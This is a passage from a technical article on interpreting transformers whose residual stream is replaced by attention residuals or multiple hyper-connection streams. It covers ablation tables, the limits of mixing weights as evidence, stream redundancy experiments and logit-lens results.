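|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 0.08 | 1.89 | −0.19 |
| Last finished block | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 1.25 |

Before MLPs, the current block had the largest weight, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current block. Removing the last finished block, which had a weight of about 0.1, had almost no effect. Javadov concludes that researchers can use the weights to form hypotheses, which they then need to test by intervention.

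The mismatch may be smaller than it looks. The weights are averages over all layers at the last token, while nearly all of the embedding's effect came from MLPs in the first third of the model, and the removals were not limited to the last token. A weight also doesn't reflect the length of the vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 50 contributes more than a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 5. Comparing the lengths of the weighted vectors at each layer would be a fairer test of the optimistic view.

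In Javadov's control, an ordinary Qwen3 loaded into the same software also produced a table of weights, with 0.84 on the current block. A fixed formula in the software generated these numbers, so they contained no information about the model.

It is also uncertain how far such results apply to Kimi K3. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports that the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers, which would mean that the layers hardly select. But the paper's reimplementation mixes cumulative sums, which become very similar with depth, whereas Kimi's formulas mix separate outputs or block sums. Javadov's formula also uses cumulative states. The reimplementation also did worse than ordinary addition at 7.6 billion parameters, with a perplexity of 18.58 compared with 17.43, while Kimi reported improvements at every size.

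### Designs that keep the sum or multiply it

Some alternatives would be more compatible with existing tools. Luo and colleagues propose keeping the ordinary running sum and also giving each layer a weighted mix of earlier outputs. This design reached a perplexity of 16.00 in the same comparison. González-Martínez and colleagues also keep the sum, and add a separate fixed-size memory that each layer reads and updates. Their model had lower perplexity than ordinary addition, mHC and Attention Residuals at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In both designs, a researcher can still read the running sum or add to it, but it no longer contains everything that later layers receive.

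Hybrids with several parallel streams are already in use. Besides the four-branch Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Raschka lists GLM-5.3-Flash, which combines Kimi Delta Attention with a four-stream version of mHC. Some interpretability work covers multi-stream models, though not hybrids. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter transformer with four mHC streams. They zeroed two streams at a time, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired.

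For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one repaired 75% to 81% of the damage, so the two are largely redundant. For streams 0 and 1, restoring stream 0 repaired 84% of the damage and restoring stream 1 only 59%. Removing a single stream could understate its importance, because another may hold much of the same information. Peng and colleagues also found that streams with similar contents were not always interchangeable, so a researcher cannot choose which stream to read by similarity alone.

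*Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) comes closest to a lens result. It applies a logit lens to each stream of models fine-tuned with mHC and finds limited evidence that one stream dominates, although earlier work on models pretrained with such connections found signal and interpretable features concentrated in a single stream. If that concentration also occurs in hybrids, applying the lens to the dominant stream might recover much of what it shows in an ordinary model; otherwise, a researcher would have to apply it to all four streams.
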